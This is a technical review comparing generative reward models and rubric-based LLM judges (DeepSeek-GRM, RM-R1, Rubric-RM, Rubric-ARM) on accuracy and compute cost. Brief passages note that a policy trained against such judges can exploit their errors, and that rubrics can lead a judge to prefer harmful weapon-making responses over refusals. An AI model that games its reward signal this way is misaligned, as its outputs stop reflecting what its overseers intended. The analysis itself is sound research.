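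The main version of DeepSeek-GRM has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's Gemma 2. Its training, like RM-R1's, begins with imitation. An older DeepSeek model judged each case three times. Liu and colleagues discarded the traces with wrong scores, and any case that the model got right all three times, because it was too easy to teach much. For some traces, they gave the model the correct answer. Those traces sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks, and removing them hurt the trained judge less than removing the traces written without the answer. This is a reason for some caution about the traces that o3 wrote for RM-R1 after being given the verdict. Training then continues with reinforcement learning that rewards correct scores, again using GRPO.

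The judge can score two responses or a whole list in the same format. On the RMB cases with more than two responses, the judge picked the best response 62.3% of the time for helpfulness and 57.0% for harmlessness when it scored the list in one trace. Comparing the best response separately with each of the others gave 62.1% and 57.5%. Listwise judging seems to lose little or no accuracy, at least for this judge, and needs only one trace per prompt.

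DeepSeek-GRM uses more compute by judging the same case several times in parallel, shuffling the responses each time, and adding up the scores. Each run generates its own principles. The sum can take more values than a single score, so ties are less likely. Liu and colleagues then trained a scalar model to estimate whether each trace's scores are right. With this filter, DeepSeek-GRM adds up only the scores from the higher-rated half of the traces.

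| Traces per case | Adding all scores | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most probable tokens | 69.9 | |
| 1, random sampling | 67.9 | |
| 8, random sampling | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32, random sampling | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report gains of 2.7 points with 8 samples and 3.1 with 32 over a single random sample. A user who wanted only one trace would have the model choose its most probable token at every step, which already gives 69.9%. Compared with that, 8 samples add 0.7 points and 32 add 1.1.

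Most of the gain from sampling comes from the first eight samples. Each additional trace adds about 0.4 points on average from 1 random sample to 8, but less than 0.02 from 8 to 32. Filtering the eight traces is a much better use of compute than writing 24 more, since it adds 1.4 points instead of 0.4 and only requires reading the traces.

Liu and colleagues also compare repeated sampling with a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 samples from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5%, about the same as one trace from a 671-billion-parameter version (88.4%). But 32 traces from the smaller model take more arithmetic than one equally long trace from the larger model, even counting two operations per token for every parameter in both. The actual gap is wider, because the larger model is a mixture of experts and activates only some of its parameters for each token. The larger model also had less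 training as a judge and no reinforcement learning. The smaller model with 8 samples and the filter is stronger evidence for repeated sampling, since it scored 89.8% with much less arithmetic than 32 samples.

Sampling more traces doesn't help when all of them lack the knowledge needed to judge a response. On a set of cases with checkable answers, mostly in maths, science and code, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% with one trace and 60.4% with 32. A scalar model with the same base and compatible training data scored 66.7%. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer to each question, it scored 91.6%. RM-R1 is instructed to solve the problem first, to try to produce the correct answer itself.

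*Reward Reasoning Model* reports that, on the maths part of the same benchmark, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.4% with 32 samples and RRM-7B scored 88.0% with a single trace. RRM's base model had much more maths training than DeepSeek-GRM's, so the form of judging alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, it makes sense that one chain that works through a problem can be more accurate than many independent judgments of it.

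Outside maths and code, the judge that wrote more again did worse. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, as a judge on 300 RewardBench cases. It wrote far more than DeepSeek-GRM and scored 95.6% on maths and code, but only 73.3% on safety, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.0%. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM's traces grew most on maths and code, hardly at all on chat, and became slightly shorter on safety.

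### How long the traces are

Zhu and colleagues measured RM-R1 traces of about 900 tokens on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench, using RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, the version built from a reasoning model. Chen and colleagues report that this model gets 90.9% on RewardBench, the same as the Qwen model of equal size that outputs only a verdict. On RM-Bench it gets 83.9%, compared with 75.4% for the verdict-only model. The reasoning appears to add no accuracy on RewardBench and 8.5 points on RM-Bench, though the comparison is rough because the two models have different starting points.

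A training step may also have to wait longer for its last verdict than the average suggests. RM-R1 could write up to 8,192 tokens during its own training, more than seven times its average on RM-Bench.

### Does overlapping the work remove the cost?

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection about inference overhead by proposing to score one batch of rollouts while the policy generates the next. They argue that generation and judging often take similar amounts of time for complex tasks, so the practical overhead can be minimal.

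Whether the times are similar depends on the setup. For one prompt, the ratio of the arithmetic needed for writing is roughly

$$\frac{W_{\text{judge}}}{W_{\text{policy}}} \approx \frac{C \cdot J \cdot N_{\text{judge}}}{K \cdot L \cdot N_{\text{policy}}},$$

where $C$ is the number of judgments, $J$ the length of each trace, $K$ the number of rollouts, $L$ the length of each rollout, and $N$ the number of parameters in each model. If the judge is as large as the policy, writes one trace per rollout, and writes about as much as the policy does, the ratio is 1 and the argument works.

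RRM provides a less favourable example. Its developers used the 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, on questions without reference answers. The policy's accuracy on two sets of difficult exam questions rose steadily during training. For each prompt the policy wrote eight rollouts, and each rollout met four random opponents, which makes 32 comparisons. (Eight rollouts form only 28 different pairs, so a full round robin would have taken fewer.)

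If traces and rollouts both average 1,000 tokens, the judge needs about 18 times as much arithmetic as the policy. With equal hardware and one minute for generation, a step takes 19 minutes if judging follows generation and 18 if the two overlap. If the policy writes 4,000 tokens per rollout, which is plausible for a reasoning model, the ratio falls to about 4.6 and overlap saves 18% of the time. For the two stages to take equally long, the judge would need about 18 times as many GPUs as the policy in the first case and 4.6 times as many in the second.

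Overlap saves the most when the judge and the policy have separate GPUs, because each group would otherwise sit idle while the other works. If a run instead has $G$ GPUs that can do either job, and all of them first generate and then judge, a step takes $(W_{\text{policy}} + W_{\text{judge}})/G$. Splitting them into two groups in proportion to the work and running both stages at once takes the same time, because the total work is unchanged and there were no idle GPUs to use. In practice, some GPUs do wait for the last long traces in a batch, and overlap can fill those gaps.

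Liu and colleagues likewise expect eight parallel samples to add little latency, but they are more cautious about the result. They write that generative reward models are much less efficient than scalar ones, which inhibits their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They suggest writing and storing the principles in advance, so that only the critique has to be written during training.

Slow judging matters least when it all happens before training, as in RRM's DPO experiment, which used 80,000 labelled pairs. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult instructions, rose from 18.3 to 55.4 with labels from RRM-32B, 53.8 with RRM-7B and 51.9 with GPT-4o, although the margins of error for these three results overlap. At 1,000 tokens per trace, labelling the pairs would take 80 million tokens. The GRPO setup, with 32 comparisons per prompt, would use the same number of tokens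 on 2,500 prompts, or about 20 training steps of 128 prompts each.

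## Rubric-RM: a short rubric and a separate judge

DeepSeek-GRM's developers suggested writing criteria in advance, which requires a model to produce a useful rubric without seeing the responses. In the OpenRubrics paper, Liu and colleagues train one model to write such rubrics and a second to judge pairs of responses against them. They report that the combination, called Rubric-RM, is faster than reasoning judges of similar size and 8.4 points more accurate than the best of them. The speed claim is plausible, though it rests on a small test, and the accuracy gain depends heavily on how the evaluation is run.

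### Learning to write a rubric from the prompt

Rubric-RM's training data start from about 36,000 prompts from public datasets, covering general chat, instruction following, science and medicine. Each prompt has at least two responses ranked by quality, but the rankings come from different sources. For UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat responses, Liu and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-rated ones. For prompts whose instructions can be checked automatically, they preferred responses that passed every check. For science and medicine, they generated responses with several open models and ranked them with two scalar reward models, which score responses without writing an evaluation.

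In the next step, *contrastive rubric generation*, a language model reads the prompt and the ranked responses and writes criteria that explain the ranking. It first lists the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a length or a format, as *hard rules*. It then notes specific differences between the better and worse responses and turns each one into a general *principle*, such as clear structure or sound reasoning. The instructions ban any mention of the topic in the finished rubric. If the better response correctly called Zeus a myth, the rubric can list accuracy as a criterion but can't mention Zeus.

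This ban makes the rubrics more general but leaves more for the judge to work out. For the Schrödinger's cat prompt, even a generator that could explain the physics couldn't name superposition in a principle. Hard rules taken from the prompt lose much less specificity, because "fewer than two paragraphs" can appear in the rubric exactly as it does in the prompt.

The same language model then tests each rubric by using it to judge the responses without their labels. It compares every pair of responses to the prompt, and the rubric passes if the verdicts match the known preferences for at least half of the pairs. With two responses there is only one pair, so the verdict has to be right. With three responses, a rubric passes if the model reaches the right verdict on two of the three pairs, and only those two pairs go into the training data.

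This filter removes rubrics that lead to wrong verdicts, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones helped. If the model would have chosen the right response anyway, even an empty rubric would pass. A stricter filter would also have the model judge each pair without a rubric, and keep only the cases where the rubric changed the verdict.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. The rubric generator learns to reproduce the surviving rubrics from the prompt alone. The writer of those rubrics had seen the responses, so the generator has to learn which qualities usually separate good responses from bad ones. The judge learns to reproduce the evaluations and verdicts. Neither model goes through reinforcement learning.

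Liu and Wang, who co-wrote the paper, have since criticized its contrastive step. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), they argue that criteria derived from particular responses are biased by those responses and may generalize less well. Their newer system derives its rubrics by reasoning about the instruction alone.

### A judgment about paragraphs

In one of the published cases, the prompt is to describe a vivid and unique character in fewer than two paragraphs. Response A is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with piercing eyes. Response B describes a determined young woman, then continues with what looks like a quiz question about characters, and is several paragraphs long. A is labeled as the better response in the benchmark.

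Rubric-RM's generator wrote eight criteria for this prompt. Three are hard rules that repeat the prompt's requirements, including the paragraph limit. The other five are principles: the response should use sensory language and original expressions, keep a consistent tone, stay focused, and avoid unnecessary elaboration.

The judge first picks a *gatekeeper*, the most important criterion it can check objectively. Here it picked the paragraph limit, found that Response B broke it, and chose Response A. RRM-7B and JudgeLRM-7B, another reasoning judge, both chose B. JudgeLRM judged B's description more vivid. RRM considered the limit but wrongly concluded that both responses met it, then preferred the more detailed one.

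Liu and colleagues take the case to show that a judge can miss an explicit constraint even when it reasons at length. That describes JudgeLRM's mistake better than RRM's, because RRM miscounted. A rubric restates the limit for the judge, but the judge still has to count the paragraphs, and a short program could do that more reliably than any of these models.

The case also shows that much of the judge's writing can be unnecessary. One criterion settled the verdict, but the format used to create the training evaluations requires a justification of every criterion for each response, or sixteen for this rubric. A judge that stopped when exactly one response failed the gatekeeper criterion would have reached the same verdict with much less text. It would need the other criteria only when both responses passed or both failed.

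### Time and accuracy

Liu and colleagues timed seven judges on 100 randomly chosen RewardBench 2 prompts, using vLLM, a common program for running language models. The table lists these times with each judge's average accuracy on the paper's ten benchmarks. For RM-R1, the name in brackets is the model family each version started from.

| Judge | Time for 100 prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
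| JudgeLRM-7B | 25.7 s | 53.8 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 130.8 s | 70.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 170.8 s | 59.4 |
| RRM-7B | 203.4 s | 57.8 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 260.4 s | 61.7 |
| RM-R1-14B (Qwen) | 322.8 s | 69.9 |
| RM-R1-14B (DeepSeek) | 382.0 s | 71.7 |

Rubric-RM took half as long as the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B and was 8.4 points more accurate. The paper's headline figure comes from this comparison. The Qwen version of RM-R1-14B reached almost the same accuracy as Rubric-RM but took about two and a half times as long. The DeepSeek version of RM-R1-14B was 1.6 points more accurate than Rubric-RM but took almost three times as long.

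JudgeLRM was five times as fast as Rubric-RM. The model starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learns only through reinforcement learning, according to *JudgeLRM* (2025). The Qwen version of RM-R1-7B starts from the same model but took ten times as long as JudgeLRM, almost certainly because the two judges write different amounts.

JudgeLRM is faster than Rubric-RM but does poorly on harder cases. It scored 56.1% on RewardBench's harder chat pairs, not far above chance, and 29.1% on the part of RewardBench 2 about staying on topic, where Rubric-RM scored 82.2%. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, however, JudgeLRM scored 92.1% and Rubric-RM 88.2%, so the slower judge doesn't seem to help distinguish clearly good chat responses from clearly bad ones.

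Liu and colleagues attribute Rubric-RM's speed to its two short stages, which replace one long chain of reasoning. They add that users can store the rubrics and skip the first stage. A ten-criterion rubric in another of their cases has about 140 words, or perhaps 200 tokens, while a retrained Rubric-RM judge wrote traces of about 580 to 720 tokens in tests reported in *Judging in Latent Space*. If time is proportional to the number of tokens written, a rough estimate is that storing the rubrics would save about a quarter of the time, cutting 131 seconds to about 100.

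Voting adds far more time than storage saves. With five votes, Rubric-RM's average accuracy rises to 73.0%, above every judge in the table, but the paper doesn't report the time for this setting. Five traces with one shared rubric contain about four times as many tokens as a single judgment. If time scales with tokens, they would take about 530 seconds, longer than any judge in the table takes. Larger batches would reduce this time, but probably not enough to keep Rubric-RM faster than the 7-billion-parameter judges.

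### Weak points in the comparison

These timings come from only 100 prompts in one benchmark, and other measurements disagree with them. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a paper on a later rubric system, gives the same times for the other judges but lists Rubric-RM-8B at 105.1 seconds, a 20% difference for what should be the same system.

The speed ranking of the judges can also change. In the table above, the DeepSeek version of RM-R1-7B is a third faster than the Qwen version, but *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) timed both on complete benchmarks and found the DeepSeek version slower each time. Dividing its totals by the number of pairs gives 8.5 seconds per pair for the DeepSeek version and 5.2 for the Qwen version on RM-Bench, and 75 and 13 seconds on JudgeBench. A judge built on a reasoning model probably writes much more about JudgeBench's difficult questions. Rubric-RM's speed advantage might be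 larger there, but the OpenRubrics comparison doesn't test Rubric-RM's accuracy on such questions.

Without token counts, it's also hard to say why one judge is faster than another. Rubric-ARM, a later system, was faster than Rubric-RM, taking 33.5 seconds on 100 RewardBench 2 prompts. Both use the same two-model design, so having a separate rubric stage evidently doesn't determine speed by itself. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes the difference to Rubric-RM's longer rubrics.

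Rubric-RM's accuracy is also hard to compare with its competitors' because it starts from Qwen3 and they start from older models. The newer base alone doesn't explain the lead, since the original Qwen3-8B averaged only 57.7% when Liu and colleagues prompted it to write rubrics and judge with them. Fine-tuning added 12.4 points. But they didn't train a Qwen3-8B judge on the same preferences without rubrics, so the gain could come from the rubrics, the preference data or both.

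The test with commercial models is better evidence that rubrics themselves help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% accuracy when it judged directly and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of that gain came on tests of following instructions and staying on topic. On ordinary chat, the rubrics lowered its accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%.

Five of the ten benchmarks also test instruction following. Rubric-RM leads the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B by an average of 13.0 points on those five and 3.7 points on the others. None of the ten is devoted to maths or safety, although long reasoning helped RRM most on maths and code. A different mix of benchmarks could shrink the 8.4-point lead considerably.

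Rubrics written from the prompt alone may be particularly weak on safety. *Beyond Rubrics* tested the Rubric-RM judge on RewardBench with and without rubrics from its own generator. The rubrics raised accuracy on the harder chat pairs from 71.1% to 74.2% but lowered it on safety from 76.6% to 57.7%. Over the whole benchmark, the judge scored 81.4% without rubrics and 76.9% with them.

A likely explanation is the generator's instruction to turn the user's explicit requirements into hard rules. If the user asks how to make a weapon, the first hard rule may be that the response explains how. A refusal then fails the gatekeeper, and the judge prefers the harmful response. Letting the generator add a general rule about harmful requests might avoid this with almost no extra inference compute.

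### Policies trained with Rubric-RM's labels

Liu and colleagues also used Rubric-RM to label pairs for DPO, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. The table compares the resulting policy with those trained on labels from other sources. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, and InfoBench tests more open-ended ones. The last column averages scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of general chat quality.

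| Source of the labels | IFEval | InfoBench | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| ArmoRM, a scalar reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 43.2 |
| RLCF, a checklist method | 78.6 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 |

The policy trained with Rubric-RM has the best IFEval score, while training with either scalar model slightly lowered the policy's score. The Rubric-RM policy's lead in chat quality is less convincing. It is 0.7 points ahead of the policy trained with Skywork, which needs far less compute per judgment. An earlier version of the paper reported Rubric-RM's chat average as 50.6, and the difference between the two versions is larger than that 0.7-point lead.

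None of these policies learned from a reasoning judge. The paper compares training with Rubric-RM to training with a reasoning judge only on HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading rubrics written by experts. Liu and colleagues sampled four responses to each question from the policy, had each reward model label pairs of them, and trained the policy with DPO. Its score rose from 21.6 to 22.5 with ArmoRM's labels, 22.7 with RM-R1-7B's, and 23.8 with Rubric-RM's. The improvement with Rubric-RM was therefore twice that with RM-R1-7B, although the difference is only 1.1 points.

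This result is weaker than it looks because of the choice of competitor. When judging health responses, the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B, which the DPO experiment used, scored 55.4%, while the DeepSeek version scored 66.9%. Rubric-RM scored 68.3%, but it had been fine-tuned on rubrics from science and medicine, and RM-R1 had not. JudgeLRM scored 69.9% without that fine-tuning, and would have been an interesting third judge for the experiment because it is much faster.

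The judge's accuracy seems to matter little here. The Qwen version of RM-R1 was 12.9 points less accurate than Rubric-RM and not much better than chance, yet its labels still produced half the improvement. Liu and Wang likewise find that higher accuracy on preferences doesn't necessarily lead to better policies.

Some evidence suggests that a policy could exploit Rubric-RM's errors. *RUBRIC-ARROW* had several reward models choose the best of $N$ responses to each of 100 prompts, and scored their choices with a stronger language model. Rubric-RM's choices started to get worse beyond $N = 8$, as did Skywork's. With more responses to choose from, a reward model is more likely to find one that it overrates. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses much more intensively than best-of-$N$ selection does.

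Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested DPO and that the effect of such rubrics in online training still needs study. They also leave scoring single responses to future work. This limits what we can infer about GRPO from their timing. Stored rubrics would be most useful in GRPO, but Rubric-RM's pairwise verdicts would first have to be turned into scores.

### A second evaluation gives a different order

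*Judging in Latent Space* re-evaluates the same 7-billion-parameter judges on eight of the ten benchmarks, running every judge on each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. It also retrains Rubric-RM on OpenRubrics data to compare it directly with its own vector-based judge, LatentGRM. The middle column below averages the original results over the same eight benchmarks.

| Judge | Original results | Second evaluation |
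|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 49.5 | 53.7 |
| RRM-7B | 55.5 | 60.4 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, one vote | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, five votes | 70.5 | 68.1 |

With one vote each, the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B is now 1.4 points ahead of Rubric-RM, whereas it was 8.4 points behind in the original paper. Part of the change comes from leaving out two benchmarks, FollowBench and InfoBench. Liu and colleagues built the response pairs for both themselves, and in each pair one response meets all the prompt's constraints and the other breaks some. Rubric-RM had led by 19.8 points on FollowBench. Without the two benchmarks, its original overall lead falls from 8.4 to 6.8 points.

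Most of the remaining change comes from RM-R1, whose average rose by 5.2 points. Almost two-thirds of that rise comes from two benchmarks, ordinary chat (from 83.0% to 94.4%) and RewardBench 2's test of precise instruction following (from 20.6% to 35.6%). The other three competing judges also gained 10 to 20 points on precise instruction following, while Rubric-RM's score fell from 34.4% to 31.9%.

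Such a large shift suggests that the testing procedure changed, since nothing indicates that the competing judges did. The original scores on this benchmark were 9.4% for JudgeLRM and 10.0% for RRM, well below the 25% that guessing would give. Scores also seem sensitive to the setup, since the original Qwen3-8B, prompted to write and use rubrics, scored 21.9% in an earlier version of the OpenRubrics paper and 8.1% in the current one. Positional bias may explain part of the rise, because the second evaluation averages over both orders.

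Rubric-RM itself lost 3.0 points, but the second evaluation may underestimate it. That evaluation used a retrained judge, not the one Liu and colleagues released, and the LatentGRM developers had less reason to get the most out of it. They did change the rubric prompt to allow names and numbers in hard rules when the user's request requires them, which should help if anything. On the harder chat pairs, the retrained judge scored 69.8%, while *Beyond Rubrics* measured 74.2% for Rubric-RM-8B, close to the original 74.1%, so the released version is probably better.

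Rubric-RM's original score of 68.0% is 1.6 points higher than RM-R1's 66.4% in the second evaluation. This comparison mixes two procedures, but together with the 1.4-point deficit it suggests that the two judges are about equally accurate on these benchmarks. Rubric-RM's advantage over this version of RM-R1 would then be its speed, since it took about half as long per judgment in the one test that timed both. Even the retrained version of Rubric-RM with a single vote leads the other three judges by at least 4.6 points.

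With five votes, the retrained Rubric-RM scores 1.7 points higher than RM-R1-7B (Qwen), which had only one vote. By the earlier estimate, Rubric-RM's five votes would take about twice as long as RM-R1's single judgment. RM-R1 could generate a second trace in that time, but two votes can tie. A fair comparison would therefore give both judges the same time and an odd number of votes.

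## Rubric-ARM and C2: training the model that writes the rubric

Rubric-RM's generator learns by imitating another model's rubrics, and its training doesn't include a check on whether the rubrics it writes lead the judge to the right verdict. Rubric-ARM, a later system from an overlapping team, adds that check through reinforcement learning. It is about three times as fast as Rubric-RM and 4.7 points more accurate. C2 trains its rubric writer on a similar signal and lets the judge reject a bad rubric, but it takes more than twice as long as a reasoning judge without rubrics.

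### One reward for two models

Rubric-ARM has a rubric generator and a pairwise judge, both built on Qwen3-8B. Both start by imitating OpenRubrics data, as in Rubric-RM. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* then treats the rubric as a *latent action*, a hidden step between the prompt and the verdict. Nobody labels rubrics as good or bad. The data contain only prompts, pairs of responses and labels for the better response, and a rubric counts as good if it leads the judge to the label. The objective is

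$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,o^\star)}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,o) \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,r)}\big[\mathbb{1}[o = o^\star]\big],$$

where $\pi_r$ is the generator, $\pi_j$ the judge, $\theta_r$ and $\theta_j$ their parameters, $r$ the rubric, $c$ the judge's trace, $o$ its verdict and $o^\star$ the label. The quantity in the formula is the share of training pairs that the two models together get right.

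Training alternates between the judge and the generator, because if both changed at once, each would have to adapt to a model that kept changing. In the judge's phase, the generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per pair, which is stored and reused for all the judge's updates on that pair. The judge writes seven judgments of each pair, and GRPO trains it on them. In the generator's phase, the judge stays fixed. The generator writes six rubrics for a prompt, the judge applies each one once, and a rubric earns a reward of 1 if the resulting verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training runs for three such rounds, each on a new part of the data.

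Unlike the OpenRubrics filter, this training doesn't favor rubrics that make no difference to the verdict. If all six rubrics lead to the right verdict, they get the same reward, so the generator learns nothing from that pair.

The judge's reward is $R_j = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}}$, where $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards accuracy and the format reward $R_{\text{fmt}}$ requires the judge to discuss every criterion, justify its decision and then name the winner. The generator is rewarded only for accuracy. Neither reward penalizes length, and the format reward discourages the judge from saving tokens by stopping once one criterion decides the comparison.

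### Why the judge goes first

Rubric-ARM's developers train the judge before the generator in each round because they expect the generator's updates to be noisier. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$, and let $u_r$ and $u_j$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the rubric and the verdict. With a stored rubric, the variance of the judge's gradient estimate is $p(r)(1-p(r))\lVert u_j\rVert^2$. The generator's is

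$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big).$$

The first term is noise from the verdict, which the judge's estimate also has. The second arises because different rubrics push the generator's parameters in different directions. The generator's estimate is therefore noisier overall, as long as its gradients are not much smaller than the judge's. The paper assumes this but doesn't measure it. Even if the assumption holds, noisier updates don't prove that training the judge first gives a better final system.

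The developers tested the order by swapping it, and also trained a version without the format reward. The table gives accuracy on the ten benchmarks used in the OpenRubrics paper. "Precise IF" is RewardBench 2's test of precise instruction following.

| Version | All ten | Precise IF | Other nine | All ten, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 41.9 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| Generator first | 72.4 | 24.4 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
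| No format reward | 72.6 | 25.6 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

More than two-thirds of each loss comes from Precise IF. On the other nine benchmarks, swapping the order lowers the score by 0.8 points and removing the format reward lowers it by 0.6. Five votes also recover much of the loss on Precise IF, raising the two weaker versions to 39.4% and 43.8%, against 46.2% for the full system. The weaker versions seem to make more random errors on this test, which voting can correct, but few additional systematic ones. Other judges' scores on Precise IF moved by 10 to 20 points between two evaluations, so these ablations are only modest evidence for either design choice.

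### Where the speed comes from

Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds on 100 RewardBench 2 prompts, compared with 105.1 seconds for Rubric-RM. Rubric-ARM's average accuracy was 74.8%, up from 70.1% for Rubric-RM and slightly above three 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges: RM-R1 (Qwen) at 73.3%, RRM at 73.4% and RM-R1 (DeepSeek) at 74.0%. Rubric-ARM also led on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of creative writing comparisons outside its training data, with 63.2% against 60.3% for Rubric-RM and 59.8% for RM-R1-7B (Qwen).

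The comparison with reasoning judges is less reliable than the one with Rubric-RM. Rubric-ARM's developers timed both rubric systems but took the reasoning judges' times from the OpenRubrics paper by Liu and colleagues, which lists a slower time for Rubric-RM than they measured. If that difference applies to every model, Rubric-ARM is about 6.2 times as fast as RM-R1-7B (Qwen), rather than the 7.8 times implied by the published figures. The Rubric-ARM paper has no times for the 32-billion-parameter judges. Its accuracy figures for the smaller RM-R1 models also match those in the OpenRubrics paper, and RM-R1-7B (Qwen) scored about 5 points higher in a later evaluation. A lead of a point or two over the larger judges could therefore disappear under another testing procedure.

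Rubric-ARM's developers attribute its advantage over Rubric-RM to shorter lists of criteria. They give no token counts, but one published case allows a rough check. The prompt asks for an enthusiastic two-paragraph explanation of Nextcloud, a file storage program, that includes two keywords. Rubric-RM's generator wrote 12 criteria, with separate hard rules for defining Nextcloud, giving reasons to use it and comparing it with alternatives. Rubric-ARM's generator combined these three into one and wrote 8 criteria in all. The judge has to justify every criterion for each of the two responses, so the shorter list reduces the justifications from 24 to 16.

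That would make the judge about 1.5 times as fast, but the measured difference is a factor of 3.1. Fewer criteria could explain all of this only if Rubric-ARM typically wrote about a third as many as Rubric-RM. The published cases don't suggest this, since Rubric-RM wrote only eight criteria for the prompt about a vivid character. Rubric-ARM's judge probably also writes less about each criterion. Its training settings list a cutoff of 1,024 tokens for the judge and 512 for the generator. If these limits apply to the output, a judgment that ran too long would have been cut off before its verdict and earned no reward, so the judge would have learned to be brief even without a length penalty.

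A few very long traces could also distort a test with only 100 prompts. Rubric-ARM's judge has a limit of 4,096 tokens at inference. At 8 milliseconds per token, one trace of that length would take about 33 seconds, nearly as long as Rubric-ARM took for the whole test. If Rubric-RM occasionally generates a trace that long and Rubric-ARM doesn't, the total time would differ much more than the average length.

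*RUBRIC-ARROW* gives more direct evidence that rubrics can be concise without becoming less useful. It uses a similar alternating method but subtracts a penalty from the generator's reward when a rubric is long or repetitive. The system took 28.4 seconds per 100 samples and averaged 73.1% accuracy, which fell to 72.3% without the penalty. The paper doesn't give a time for the version without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on speed is unknown.

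RUBRIC-ARROW also scores each response alone, which suits GRPO better than comparing pairs. With yes-or-no answers to each criterion, 140 of 488 pairs on InfoBench ended in ties. RUBRIC-ARROW instead scores each criterion as the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false" at the judge's verdict token, which requires no extra text. This put the better response ahead in 98 of the 140 ties, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On IFBench, another instruction-following test, it did so in 68 of 115 ties, compared with 67 for random probabilities. The finer scores always provide a ranking, but in close cases it may be no better than chance.

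### A short rubric in use

A case from RewardBench shows how a short rubric can keep a judge focused on the question. The prompt begins with a description of armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent, counting both physical and psychological violence. One response discusses real war, and the other correctly describes thumb wars as a harmless game. JudgeLRM chose the response about real war, and RRM-7B kept reconsidering the question and stopped without a verdict. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote six criteria, beginning with a hard rule that the response must address whether a thumb war is violence, and the judge chose the correct response.

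The generator's instructions forbid naming the topic, as in OpenRubrics. The generator named thumb wars anyway, and the rubric would have been much less useful if it hadn't. Reinforcement learning won't train the generator to follow this rule if breaking it leads to better verdicts.

Rubric-ARM's accuracy also depends less on the order of the responses. Across six sets of test cases, reversing the order changed its accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM, 4.6 for RM-R1-7B (Qwen) and 22.1 for RRM-7B. On one instruction-following test, RRM-7B scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. A judge without positional bias would need only one call per comparison instead of two, which would halve the compute used for judging. But stable average accuracy doesn't show that one call is enough, because reversing the order could still make many correct verdicts wrong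 and a similar number of wrong ones correct.

### Rubric-ARM as the reward

In its online experiment, Rubric-ARM trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote a reference response with greedy decoding, then sampled six rollouts. The judge compared each rollout with the reference in both orders, using the same rubric for all 12 comparisons. Each rollout's reward was the fraction of its two comparisons that it won (0, 0.5 or 1).

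The developers also trained a policy with RM-R1 as the reward model, and the table includes their DPO results on the same benchmarks. For DPO, the policy wrote two responses per prompt, and the judge labelled each pair in both orders. They trained only on pairs with consistent verdicts. Iterative DPO repeats this process with new responses from the updated policy. The AlpacaEval column averages the raw and length-corrected win rates, and the last column averages the three benchmarks.

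| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 28.2 | 34.9 | 46.8 |
| DPO with Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 33.7 | 44.2 | 52.4 |
| DPO with Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 35.0 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Iterative DPO with Rubric-ARM | 80.8 | 35.4 | 48.0 | 54.7 |
| GRPO with RM-R1 | 78.4 | 30.6 | 48.0 | 52.3 |
| GRPO with Rubric-ARM | 81.0 | 34.8 | 50.5 | 55.4 |

GRPO with Rubric-ARM gives the best average, 3.1 points above GRPO with RM-R1. The paper doesn't state which size of RM-R1 was used or whether the two runs had the same compute. The missing size is the bigger problem because the largest Qwen version of RM-R1 is 11.6 points more accurate than the smallest on the ten judging benchmarks, so a different size might have changed the result. Unequal compute is less of a concern if both runs had the same number of steps, because RM-R1 would have used several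 times as much compute for judging and still produced a weaker policy.

Both GRPO policies improved much more on AlpacaEval's raw win rate than on the length-corrected one. With Rubric-ARM, the raw rate rose by 22.7 points and the corrected rate by 8.6. With RM-R1, the increases were 19.7 and 6.5 points. Longer answers therefore probably explain part of the raw gain, and an overall average that includes the raw rate makes both judges look more useful than they are.

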